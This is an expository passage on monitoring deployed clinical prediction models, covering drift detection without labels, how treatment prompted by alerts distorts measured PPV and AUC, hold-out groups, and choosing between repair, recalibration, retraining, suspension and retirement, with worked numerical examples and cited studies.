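Agreement was clearly informative, but the detector was still wrong in 138 studies where the networks fully agreed. These were under 5% of all studies but 23% of the detector's errors. Most involved very faint haemorrhages, or features that closely resemble a haemorrhage, which all six systems misclassified. A radiologist who checked less carefully whenever the networks agreed could miss these errors.

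Fang and colleagues also estimated the effect of having a radiologist re-examine the studies with the least agreement, assuming the radiologist always reached the right answer. They compared the relative gain in accuracy with the share of all studies that would be reviewed unnecessarily.

| Share of patients with a haemorrhage | Detector positive: gain / unnecessary reviews | Detector negative: gain / unnecessary reviews |
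|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

The extra reviews were most useful when the detector reported a haemorrhage. When it reported none and haemorrhages were uncommon, it was usually right, so the reviews found few errors. The gains would be smaller in practice, since radiologists also make mistakes on difficult scans.

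The five networks needed thousands of labelled scans for training, and Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that each new task would need its own labelled data. Much of the labelling therefore takes place before deployment. They also report that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and racial group.

Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but they did not test this. A new scanner that affected the networks differently would probably reduce agreement. A run of patients with small haemorrhages might also reduce it, even if the detector worked as well as ever. A more serious problem for six-month mortality models is that agreement could stay high while their predictions became less accurate. Five models trained before a new cancer drug came into use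 would all overestimate risk afterwards, but could still agree perfectly.

### Provisional limits

Any label-free method can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, so a hospital can treat the early limits it sets with these methods as provisional. Crossing a limit starts an investigation and perhaps a temporary precaution, such as asking a clinician to check each alert before anyone acts on it. When the labels arrive, the team uses them to confirm or reverse that decision. The team should write down in advance when it will have enough labels and what result would settle the question.

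For the mortality model with 60 alerts a month, a plan might look like this:

| Time after the suspected change | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | Features, predictions, alert rate, uptake | Look for faults and decide on temporary precautions |
| 4 months | 90-day deaths among the first 60 alerted patients | Tighten the precautions if there are six or fewer, where 12 would be expected |
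| 8.4 months | Six-month labels for the first 142 alerts | Confirm the failure if PPV is below about 33%; lift the precautions if it is above about 36% |

If the model were stable, six or fewer deaths at four months would occur about 3% of the time. More than six would not be reassuring, because 60 patients are too few to detect anything but a severe failure.

The final limits come from testing both possibilities. With 142 labels, an observed PPV below 33% is unlikely if the true value is still 40%, and one above 36% is unlikely if the true value has fallen to 30%. If the observed PPV is between 33% and 36%, the team keeps the precautions in place and waits for more labels.

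If the team tests PPV every month as labels arrive, it has several chances of a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate rises above 5%. Solozobov points to "anytime-valid" methods, which keep that rate at its stated level however often the team tests. These methods generally need more data than a single planned test, so a team that checks monthly will probably wait longer for a firm answer.

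Label delay also limits how a hospital can respond to an early alarm. The hospital can repair a data feed or pause the alerts the same day, but it can't immediately retrain the model on the new conditions. Three months after a change, every patient with a complete six-month label received their prediction before the change. A model retrained then would relearn the old relation between features and death.

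## Outcomes altered by the model's own use

An outcome label can be prompt and correctly recorded but still misleading if the model's use changed the outcome. For example, a model may warn that a patient is heading for septic shock, and early antibiotics may prevent it. The warning was right, but the hospital counts it as a false alarm because the shock never happened. Researchers call predictions that change their own outcomes performative. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in 2019 that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate.

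### How treatment lowers the measured PPV

Suppose alerted patients have a 40% risk of the outcome if nobody treats them, and treatment halves that risk. If clinicians treat 80% of them, the measured PPV is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%, or 24%. If clinicians treat only 20%, it is 36%. In general:

measured PPV = untreated risk × (1 − uptake × effectiveness)

Uptake is the share of alerted patients who receive the treatment, and effectiveness is the proportion by which treatment cuts the risk. The formula assumes that only alerted patients receive the treatment and that clinicians do not select the sicker ones among them for it.

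A silent trial before launch would have measured a PPV of 40%. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a trigger fires when PPV drops below 30%. It therefore fires at 80% uptake, when the alerts prevent 16 outcomes per 100 patients and PPV falls to 24%, but not at 20% uptake, when clinicians ignore most alerts. More data would not help, because about 53 labelled alerts would already give the hospital an 80% chance of finding the drop to 24% statistically significant.

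Taking the baseline from the first months of use removes this false alarm but can hide a real failure. If the baseline is 24% and uptake later falls to 20%, the untreated risk of alerted patients would have to drop from 40% to below 16% before the trigger fired.

Treatment distorts the AUC as well. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published hospital model. They varied how often flagged patients received treatment and how often it prevented the outcome. As both approached 100%, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions had not changed. The model seemed to rank patients backwards (an AUC below 0.5) because treatment prevented outcomes among high-scoring patients but not among low-scoring ones.

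### Reading uptake and performance together

A team that tracks PPV but not the treatment rate cannot tell whether the model, that rate or both have changed. The table shows the measured PPV for the original model and for a deteriorated model whose alerted patients would have only a 30% risk if untreated.

| Untreated risk of alerted patients | 80% treated | 50% treated | 20% treated |
|---|---|---|---|
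| 40% (original model) | 24% | 30% | 36% |
| 30% (deteriorated model) | 18% | 22.5% | 27% |

If the model deteriorates and uptake falls from 80% to 20%, the measured PPV rises from 24% to 27%. Deterioration and falling uptake may well occur together, since clinicians tend to stop following a model that has become less accurate. A steady PPV is therefore reassuring only if uptake has also been steady. If uptake has fallen, PPV should have risen, and the team should investigate if it has not.

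A team can estimate the untreated risk by dividing the measured PPV by (1 − uptake × effectiveness). Uncertainty about the treatment's effectiveness makes this estimate less precise, especially when uptake is high. If effectiveness could be anywhere between 30% and 60%, a measured PPV of 24% at 80% uptake implies an untreated risk between 32% and 46%. At 20% uptake, a measured PPV of 36% implies an untreated risk between 38% and 41%.

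Ansari and colleagues show that treatment does not bias the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who avoid the outcome, as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. A rise in the outcome rate among unflagged patients is therefore a useful warning sign even when treatment has distorted the positive predictive value (PPV). The assumption fails if doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance and treat unflagged patients less.

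Sensitivity can help show whether treating flagged patients caused a fall in PPV. If treatment prevents outcomes only among these patients, sensitivity falls too, because a larger share of the remaining outcomes occurs among the unflagged. For the veterans' risk score, if extra care had prevented enough outcomes in the top tenth of risk to explain the fall in PPV, sensitivity would have dropped from about 48% to 42%. Sensitivity hardly changed, so extra care is unlikely to be the main explanation.

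### When the alert produces the label

An alert can also make its own prediction come true. Stanford's arterial disease model, for instance, predicts a diagnosis that doctors can make only in patients they test. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. The disease is present in 20% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others. Doctors normally test 10% of each group, but alerts raise the figure to 50% among flagged patients. If the test is always right:

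| | Measured without alerts | Measured with alerts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 31% | 69% | 31% |

The alerts have made the model look much better by finding disease that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed. This is good for patients, but it is not evidence that the predictions have improved. If doctors later stop ordering the tests, PPV will fall and a performance trigger may fire, although the model will again not have changed. Statisticians call this verification bias, and testing a random sample of patients from both groups would avoid it.

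The problem is worst when the label is the recommended action itself. If Mayo's Control Tower used "received palliative care" as its label, every alert that led to palliative care would count as a correct prediction. The PPV would then largely measure uptake.

When a model predicts death, a self-fulfilling prediction can mean that patients were harmed. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give the example of a patient who dies because a prediction led doctors to choose palliative over curative care. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) examine such cases in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A prediction that prompts a conversation about a patient's wishes need not cause harm. But if doctors withdrew treatment from flagged patients who could have survived, the resulting deaths would raise the model's PPV.

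Both biases can affect the same model. A readmission model may prompt follow-up that keeps patients at home, but emergency doctors may also be more willing to readmit patients the model has labelled high-risk. The measured PPV could therefore rise or fall.

### What a retrained model learns

Retraining on altered outcomes carries the monitoring error into patient care. In the example with 80% uptake, 24% of alerted patients have the outcome, and the rate is that low only because most of them were treated. A model retrained on their records predicts a 24% risk for similar patients.

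Suppose the cut-off for an alert is 30%. The retrained model stops flagging these patients, clinicians stop treating them, and their risk returns to 40%. If the hospital retrains again, the next model learns the 40% risk and the alerts resume. These patients would go untreated under every second version of the model.

Checking the new model against recent data would not reveal the problem. The new model predicts a 24% risk, which matches the rate in the recent records, so it looks well calibrated, while the old model seems to overestimate risk. The new model would therefore pass a rule requiring it to perform at least as well as the old one on recent data.

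Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse repeated retraining in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assume that a higher score leads to more treatment and that each new model learns the latest risks perfectly. Successive scores then eventually either settle at one value or alternate between two. They alternate if a small change in the score greatly changes treatment and risk, as it does near a fixed cut-off.

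A score that settles at one value can also be harmful. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If treatment is proportional to the predicted risk, the score might settle at about 30%. That prediction matches the observed outcomes, but it leads to milder treatment than a patient with an untreated risk of 50% needs.

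The bias can also affect how a model weighs individual features. Liley and colleagues give the example of a score that identifies a drug as a risk factor for emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them are admitted. If the next model is trained on the original prescriptions and these later outcomes, it will underestimate the drug's danger.

Retraining can raise a model's false positive rate when its alerts influence the labels it is retrained on. Gower-Winter and Krempl cite research in which this happened after clinicians relied too heavily on a model.

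### Withholding alerts from a random group

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for some patients at random. The model still computes their risks, but clinicians treat these patients as they would without the model. In the example, the PPV in this hold-out group would be 40% whatever the uptake among other patients. The hospital could also retrain the model on the hold-out group's records.

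A comparison between the groups shows whether alerts affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of patients needed in each group:

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

Here *a* and *b* are the outcome rates with and without alerts, and 3.84 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. For rates of 24% and 40%, the formula gives 65 patients per group, but a test of that size would miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 133 per group. If uptake is only 20%, so that the rates are 36% and 40%, that number rises to about 2,300. Withholding genuine alerts avoids a risk in their own design, which assigns predictions at random to everyone before a model exists and so could give alarming predictions to low-risk patients.

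The ethical objection is that patients in the hold-out group may miss effective treatment. If the hospital has 60 alerts a month and withholds one in five, it would take about a year to collect the 142 patients needed to detect a fall in the untreated risk from 40% to 30%. If the model had not changed, those patients would have about 23 more bad outcomes than if clinicians had seen their alerts. Ansari and colleagues compare the arrangement to a perpetual randomised trial and argue that it becomes harder to defend once the model is part of standard care.

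Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing a hold-out group can do more harm than having one, because a badly updated model affects everyone. In the example, a retrained model that stopped flagging all 60 patients a month would cause as many extra outcomes in less than two and a half months. But the hospital could also avoid that harm by not retraining. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a hold-out group is also better than not retraining, provided that the population is large enough and the true risks drift substantially.

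In their analysis, the total harm from inaccurate predictions and withheld scores grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm, or half as much per person. They apply the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. A hold-out group that is too small will make the updated score inaccurate, while one that is too large will leave more women than necessary without a score to guide their treatment.

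*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the hold-out group. Simple random selection gives the most representative sample, but patients do not choose to take part. Selecting whole hospitals or areas keeps care consistent within each place but creates differences between places. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice but will probably produce an unrepresentative group. Even consent may not justify withholding a score if a patient could come to serious harm.

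The model may still influence the hold-out group, because doctors who have learned from past alerts may treat similar patients the same way without one. This problem is smaller if whole hospitals go without alerts. Other models can also change the outcomes. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation with intensive care data in which models could impair both their own performance and that of other models. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes one of the researchers, who recommends that hospitals track which patients machine-learning predictions have affected.

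### Monitoring only untreated patients

Monitoring only the patients who received standard care doesn't require withholding anything from anyone. At 80% uptake, 12 of the 60 alerted patients each month go untreated, as many as in the hold-out group above, but here doctors choose which ones. If doctors treat the sickest patients, those left untreated might have a risk of 30%, even though the average risk without treatment for all alerted patients is 40%.

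*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when a team can ignore this selection. The method compares outcomes among patients with similar predicted risks, because untreated patients mostly have low scores. It works under either of two conditions.

Conditional exchangeability is the assumption that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have had the same outcomes under standard care. This holds if doctors base treatment only on the prediction. If they also use other recorded information, such as age, the team can compare patients who match on that information too.

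The second condition allows doctors to use information that the record lacks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. In the example, the untreated patients' risk is always 10 points below the risk for all alerted patients. If the untreated patients' risk falls from 30% to 20%, the team can infer that the risk for all alerted patients has fallen from 40% to 30%. But if doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients and the gap widens to 15 points, the untreated patients' risk falls from 30% to 25% without any change in the model. Neither condition can be confirmed from the records alone.

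The monitor is a cumulative sum of the differences between outcomes and expected risks. Its limits adjust as the mix of untreated patients changes, for instance because clinicians come to trust the model more. In simulations with a 10% false alarm rate, Feng and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian monitor and with one that gives extra weight to the kinds of patients who rarely go untreated.

Their monitor detected lost calibration most often at low and medium levels of clinician trust. At high trust, it did about as well as the Bayesian monitor, while the weighted monitor detected nothing because almost no high-risk patients went untreated. Detection was generally slower when clinicians trusted the model more. The main simulations assumed conditional exchangeability, the method's first condition, so they show how well the method works when that condition holds but not how often it holds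 in hospitals.

The team also tested the method on a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery, using 2,434 patient records from the University of California, San Francisco. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, but the cause is uncertain. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, which may have changed which patients went untreated. The false alarm rate was set at 20%, and a continually retrained version of the model had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.59.

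Untreated patients are less suitable for retraining. A constant bias cancels out when a team measures change, but a model trained on these patients would learn a risk of 30% instead of the correct 40%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore insist that a hospital must deliberately create a hold-out group.

### Adjusting for who received treatment

A team can also use treated patients' outcomes if it accounts for how treatment was assigned. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) compare six ways to do so in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days, both if clinicians book a follow-up appointment within five days and if they discharge the patient without one.

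The six procedures pair each of three monitoring criteria with each of two data sources. Clinicians choose who gets an appointment in the first source, while the hospital randomises patients with known probabilities in the second.

| Criterion | Assumptions with randomised data | Assumptions with ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV stay above set minimums | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
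| PPV and NPV stay above set minimums in each subgroup | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any subgroup | None | Conditional exchangeability |

Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option. The first two criteria need it because they weight patients by how unusual their treatment was. If only one in ten patients of some kind goes without an appointment, each one who does counts ten times. With ordinary data, the team must first run the model for a while to learn the treatment probabilities. The third criterion avoids the weights by comparing each patient's outcome with the predicted risk under the option that patient received. Its alarms are harder to interpret, though, because they may concern a small subgroup or a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

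Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 500 patients and followed the monitoring procedures for up to 4,000. The 12 scenarios varied the size of the change, the patients affected, and whether it altered risk with or without an appointment. An unadjusted monitor detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, partly because PPV had already dropped when the model went live, but was among the slowest in some other scenarios.

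Of the adjusted procedures, those using the third criterion were consistently the most powerful. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group. For the third criterion, randomised and ordinary data performed similarly, so Feng and colleagues consider ordinary data a reasonable choice. However, the simulated clinicians chose treatment using only the model's predictions, which guaranteed conditional exchangeability, whereas real clinicians also see how ill a patient looks.

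Ansari and colleagues object that both of these studies provide tests for change without estimating current performance. A hospital that has set a minimum PPV needs an estimate. They propose:

corrected PPV = measured PPV − (model's effect on the overall outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the running example, suppose the model flags 10% of patients and clinicians treat 80% of those, or 8% of all patients. Treatment lowers each treated patient's risk by 20 percentage points, so the model lowers the overall outcome rate by 1.6 points. Dividing by the 10% of patients flagged gives a reduction of 16 points among them, and the corrected PPV is 24% plus 16 points, or 40%. If some patients already received the treatment before deployment, the team subtracts the treatment's effect on those patients.

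The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors often treat the sickest patients, which makes a treatment look less effective than it is. If the team estimated a benefit of 10 points instead of 20, the corrected PPV would be 32%, and a sound model might appear to have deteriorated. In simulations with a million patients, the corrected measures closely tracked the true ones. But the simulated clinicians, too, never acted on information missing from the records, so the simulations did not test the method's most likely source of error. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, which excludes sepsis models that update their scores throughout a stay.

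Adding treatment to the prediction model as another feature is simpler but can make the problem worse. Because doctors treat sicker patients, treatment may appear to raise risk in an ordinary model. *Making predictions under interventions* warns against a similar shortcut, in which a clinician changes a patient's inputs to the values expected after treatment and reads off the new risk. That risk is based on patients who had those values in the training data, and it may differ from the patient's actual risk after treatment.

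Chislett and colleagues doubt that most UK healthcare settings can record which treatments a score prompted, and a doctor may not know how much a score influenced a decision. Hospitals with detailed alert logs are better able to record this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, designed to distinguish drift caused by a model from other drift.

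### Running the model silently

A model that runs silently, with its predictions hidden from clinicians, cannot alter its own labels. Amsterdam's blood culture model ran this way. Running a model silently before launch doesn't take away anything patients already had, but the baseline it provides becomes outdated as the hospital changes.

When a hospital runs a replacement model silently beside the live one, clinicians still respond to the live model's alerts, and their responses alter the outcomes used to judge the replacement. To get unaltered outcomes, the hospital has to stop the live alerts as well.

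Stopping alerts for everyone would yield the 142 patients in about 2.4 months instead of a year. The expected harm is the same as in the hold-out group, about 23 extra outcomes, but the hospital would have no patients with alerts from the same months for comparison, so a seasonal change could be mistaken for a change in the model. If a hospital has to pause alerts for another reason, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis model in 2020, it can keep the model scoring in the background and collect labels unaffected by alerts without withholding any more of them.

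## Choosing between repair, recalibration, retraining and withdrawal

A hospital that finds a problem with a model can repair the data feed, move the cut-off, recalibrate the model, retrain it, suspend it or retire it. These responses are listed roughly from least to most drastic. Each suits different causes, and the wrong one can make the problem worse. For example, retraining a model on data from a faulty feed builds the fault into the new version.

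### Repairing the data feed or moving the cut-off

Repair is appropriate for any fault in how data passes from the patient's record to the model, such as a missing result, a new laboratory code or a change of units. It needs no outcome labels, because staff only have to compare the model's inputs with the record.

Computing problems may be the most common faults. Faust and colleagues published 14 entries from the error log of Mayo Clinic's Control Tower, covering August 2019 to May 2023. Thirteen were computing problems, such as an unannounced server reboot, a late overnight database update, and a change to the store of diagnosis codes that broke a query. The other entry, about troponin, was a shift in the inputs. The sample probably overstates the share of computing problems, since the team compiled it from emails with IT staff and had no outcome labels that could have revealed a loss of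 accuracy.

Staff can sometimes act before a fault occurs. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) divides maintenance into preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive work. Preventive work takes place during development and includes choosing features that are likely to stay stable. Preemptive work means tracking planned changes to software, codes and guidelines, and adjusting the model before they take effect. Responsive work relies on monitoring data, and reactive work relies on complaints from users. Preemptive work could have prevented the troponin problem at Mayo if someone had told the team about the new code in advance. But nobody can foresee every change, and users complain only after they have seen bad predictions.

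A successful repair changes the model's scores again. If the hospital lowered the cut-off to compensate for missing results, it has to restore the old value at the same time, or clinicians will get too many alerts. It should also rescore current patients whom the model assessed with incomplete data.

Moving the cut-off suits a model that still ranks patients well but produces too many or too few alerts. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a change in the patients can substantially alter how many are above the cut-off, even if the ranking stays intact and calibration remains good enough. A team can estimate the new number of alerts from stored predictions alone, but it needs labels to know how many outcomes a higher cut-off would miss. In the Toronto children's hospital's illustration, the higher of the two cut-offs missed most of the outcomes. If the alerts are correct but the hospital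 has too few staff, raising the cut-off rations care, so clinicians rather than data scientists should make that decision.

### Recalibrating or retraining

Recalibration suits a model that ranks patients well but gives risks that are too high, too low or too extreme. A common method adjusts the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of risk / (1 − risk):

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

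Changing *a* raises or lowers every predicted risk, and changing *b* spreads the risks out or pulls them together. If the death rate doubles from 4% to 8% and the odds rise by the same factor for everyone, *a* is 0.74 and *b* is 1. A predicted risk of 20% then becomes 34%. With a cut-off of 25%, the recalibrated model flags every patient whose old predicted risk was at least 13.8%. Lowering the old model's cut-off to 13.8% would flag the same patients, but clinicians would still see risks that were too low.

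Recalibration needs fairly few labels because it estimates only one or two numbers. With 100 outcomes, a team can estimate the average risk to within about 20% of its true value. Amsterdam's emergency department would need about three months to collect that many positive blood cultures. But recalibration cannot improve how the model ranks patients, and a single correction for everyone may help some groups more than others, as it did in the veterans' surgery study. If treatment has lowered the outcome rate among alerted patients, recalibration will lower their predicted risks too, which carries the same danger as retraining on those outcomes.

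Retraining is appropriate when the relation between features and outcome has changed, or when clinicians have started using a new test or treatment that the model has no feature for. It needs many more labels than recalibration, and they have to come from after the change. The records used to develop the Penn mortality model, for example, included more than 1,000 deaths.

Retraining on only the newest data can backfire, though. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared ways of updating a model that predicted which weeks would bring more than three long episodes of severe high blood sugar. They used glucose sensor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. They split each of four datasets into six periods and repeatedly retrained the model on all past data, a random sample of past data, or only the latest period.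 They also kept one version unchanged.

The versions trained on all past data or on the random sample had the highest and steadiest AUCs. Training on the latest period alone produced larger swings in AUC and wider gaps between patient groups. The unchanged model was not always the worst.

The random sample was about as large as one period's data, so the number of records does not explain the difference, but the number of patients might. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 patients, each belonging to a single period. The latest period therefore contained about 17 to 30 patients on average, while the random sample drew on all patients seen so far. A hospital with thousands of patients a month might get better results from recent data, especially after an abrupt change such as a new drug, when older records would reflect a relation that no longer holds.

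Bilionis and colleagues also count flips, which are cases whose classification changes after an update. Two versions can perform equally well overall and still disagree about individuals. If both versions flag 100 of 1,000 patients and have a PPV of 40%, but only 60 patients are on both lists, the update has moved 80 patients across the cut-off. A doctor who sees a patient drop off the list after the update may think the patient has improved.

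Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, treat retraining as an option once the team has found the root cause of a shift, rather than as an automatic response. They want each update to have a documented version, a responsible approver and a plan for returning to the old model. Faust and colleagues are more willing to retrain routinely, which they think may be good practice if staff have the time, because newer data reflect current care. A hospital can follow both pieces of advice by ruling out faults before each retraining and testing every new version silently before it goes live.

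### Suspending the model

Suspension suits a serious problem whose cause is unknown or will take time to fix. It needs no labels, so a hospital can suspend a model the same day. Mayo Clinic prepared four kinds of color-coded message for clinical staff. Blue meant that the tool was working normally, green that its layout had changed slightly, yellow that staff should use it at their discretion (for example, because the scores were a day old), and red that they should stop using it until the team had fixed the problem.

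While a model is off, patients lose whatever benefit it provided. For the Penn model at its 27% cut-off, that was the equivalent of 6.7 timely conversations per 1,000 patients. A suspension can also last longer than expected. After IT furloughs at Mayo during the pandemic, staff took up to a week to fix faults that they could usually have fixed the same day.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends preparing a substitute workflow before launch so care can continue if the hospital takes the tool offline. For example, a palliative care team might go back to reviewing a daily list of patients with advanced cancer. The hospital should also set a date for deciding what to do next, or the pause may become permanent without anyone having decided to retire the tool.

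### Reading the four signals together

No single signal identifies the right response, but the combination often narrows it down.

| Features | Predictions | Clinicians' use | Performance | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changes suddenly or goes missing | May shift | Steady at first | Not yet known | Broken feed, new code or new units | Repair the feed; suspend the model if the feature is important |
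| Several related ones move gradually | Move with them | More or fewer alerts to answer | Calibration steady | Different patients | Keep the model; check staffing and the cut-off |
| Images change at one site | Alert rate jumps there | More overrides | PPV falls, AUC steady | New scanner or software | Choose a cut-off for that site, using labels |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Calibration worse, AUC steady | Outcome more or less common for the same inputs | Recalibrate |
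| Steady | Steady | Steady or falling | AUC and calibration worse | Changed relation between features and outcome | Add precautions; retrain when new labels arrive |
| Steady | Steady | High or rising | PPV and sensitivity fall | Treatment prevents outcomes | Estimate the untreated risk before changing the model |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | Steady | New screen, new staff or alert fatigue | Repair the workflow |

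Several causes can act together, so the table shows only where to look first. For example, concept drift and successful treatment can both lower PPV, and the log of clinicians' responses may be the quickest way to tell them apart.

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest a different order, in which the team first checks whether performance has fallen, then looks for changes in patients or measurements, and finally reviews how staff assign labels. For a model that predicts a six-month outcome, that order could leave a broken data feed in place for half a year. The team should check the feed first because it can do so immediately.

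### How urgently to respond

How quickly to act depends on more than the cause of the drift. The working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator assesses the risk from drift by its speed, magnitude, cause and impact.

| Factor | What the team has to establish | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | How fast the change is, and in which direction | Days or weeks after a new device arrives; 5–10 years for a change in demographics |
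| Magnitude | How large the change is, in a unit that suits the task | Fall in AUC; calibration error; number of patients whose care would differ |
| Cause | What most plausibly produced it | Patients, clinical practice, measurements or labels |
| Impact | Who or what it could harm | Patient safety, legal compliance, data protection, fairness, workload |

A sudden, large drift in a triage system may call for immediate suspension and a report to the authorities. For a small, gradual drift in a screening tool, closer monitoring and recalibration at the next planned update may be enough. An unexpected improvement is also worth checking because, for example, the model's alerts may have started to influence the labels used to measure its performance.

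Of the three measures of magnitude in the table, the number of patients whose care would differ is the easiest to discuss with clinicians, and a team can sometimes calculate it without outcome data. If 25 albumin results failed to reach the model last month, staff can find them in the charts, rescore those patients and count how many cross the cut-off. Each patient who does went without an alert. If none do, the repair is less urgent.

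A sudden drift can cross both the warning level and the action level on the working group's chart before anyone investigates. The group gives no numbers for either level because acceptable risk depends on the tool's purpose. Extra false positives may be acceptable in a screening program if they mainly add work, but a triage tool needs tighter limits if even a few more missed cases could be dangerous.

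An intervention may not return drift to zero as the chart shows. Recalibration, for example, can correct the average risk without restoring the ranking of patients by risk. Yousef and colleagues' advice to investigate first is also safer than Rotalinti and colleagues' view that a sudden, large drift from a new policy or guideline would probably trigger a model update "regardless of root cause". A new guideline might change only which tests doctors order, or it might change patients' outcomes, and these call for different updates.

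### Letting costs set the limit

A hospital can set a numerical limit by weighing the harm of acting when nothing is wrong against the harm of waiting when something is. For example, suppose a monthly performance figure is normally distributed around its baseline, a failure lowers it by two month-to-month standard deviations, and the model is failing in 5% of months. The hospital judges a month of undetected failure to be 20 times as bad as a needless investigation.

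If the limit is a fall of one standard deviation, 15.9% of stable months lead to a needless investigation and 15.9% of failing months go unnoticed. The average monthly cost of these mistakes is:

0.95 × 0.159 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.159 × 20 = 0.31

Replacing a sound model is a more serious mistake, because it takes months of work and may leave patients with a worse model. In the last column, this mistake has an assigned loss of 60 units.

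| Limit, in standard deviations | Stable months that trigger action | Failing months missed | Average cost if the action is to investigate | Average cost if the action is to replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.36 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.31 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.9 |

One standard deviation is the cheapest of these limits for starting an investigation. For replacing the model, it costs ten times as much as a limit of three. In general, the cheapest limit under these assumptions is:

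*s*/2 + (1/*s*) × ln[(*C*₁/*C*₂) × (1 − *f*)/*f*]

In the formula, *s* is the size of a failure in standard deviations, *C*₁ is the cost of acting needlessly, *C*₂ is the cost of a missed month, and *f* is the share of months in which the model is failing. The formula gives 0.97 for investigating and 3.0 for replacing.

A limit of one standard deviation is therefore defensible as a trigger for review if the hospital uses the month-to-month standard deviation and accepts roughly these costs. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model is failing in only 1% of months, the best limit for an investigation rises to 1.8 standard deviations. The calculation also covers only one signal and treats each month separately. A cumulative sum would detect lasting failures better, but the hospital would still have to choose its limit by weighing the same two costs.

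Limits chosen without this step can trigger action too often or too rarely. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example in which a team revalidates a model if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. If 10% means a relative change, Amsterdam's rate of positive cultures would only have to move from 13.4% to above 14.7% or below 12.1%, which would happen by chance alone in about 28% of quarters. If it means 10 percentage points, the rate would have to rise above 23.4% or fall below 3.4%.

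### Grounds for retirement

Retirement is justified when patients would be no worse off without the model and no reasonable repair would change that. The clearest case is a model with no net benefit at any cut-off that clinicians could defend. Clinicians have to set the range of cut-offs before the evaluation, so that the team cannot justify keeping a model by searching for a cut-off at which it happens to score well. If clinicians treat the patients a model flags, treatment can prevent the predicted outcomes and make correct predictions look wrong, so the team should also estimate what the outcomes would have been without treatment.

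Sometimes the model could help in principle, but the hospital cannot remove the cause of the problem. The laboratory may have stopped running a test the model depends on, or the vendor may refuse to change the software. A small hospital may also see too few outcomes to retrain the model before conditions change again.

An accurate model can also lose its purpose. If every inpatient over 80 starts to receive a palliative care review, a model that selects which of them to review adds nothing. A better tool can make a model redundant, but the hospital should compare the two on the same recent patients, because results from different periods or hospitals may reflect differences in the patients.

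The last reason to withdraw a model is that nobody acts on its predictions. As with the sepsis alerts that staff rarely acknowledged, the hospital needs to know before withdrawing it whether the model helps in ways the logs do not record, and whether a better workflow would increase its use.

### Why hospitals have retired AI tools

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, retired a model that was still performing appropriately. The model predicted which days would be especially busy in one hospital's emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra physician. Average patient numbers then rose and the hospital increased its regular staffing, so it no longer needed the extra shift or the predictions.

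Drift played a part because the number of patients had changed, but retraining would only have produced accurate predictions that nobody needed. Asking managers each year whether they still used the model would have revealed this, even if monitoring its features, predictions and AUC might not have.

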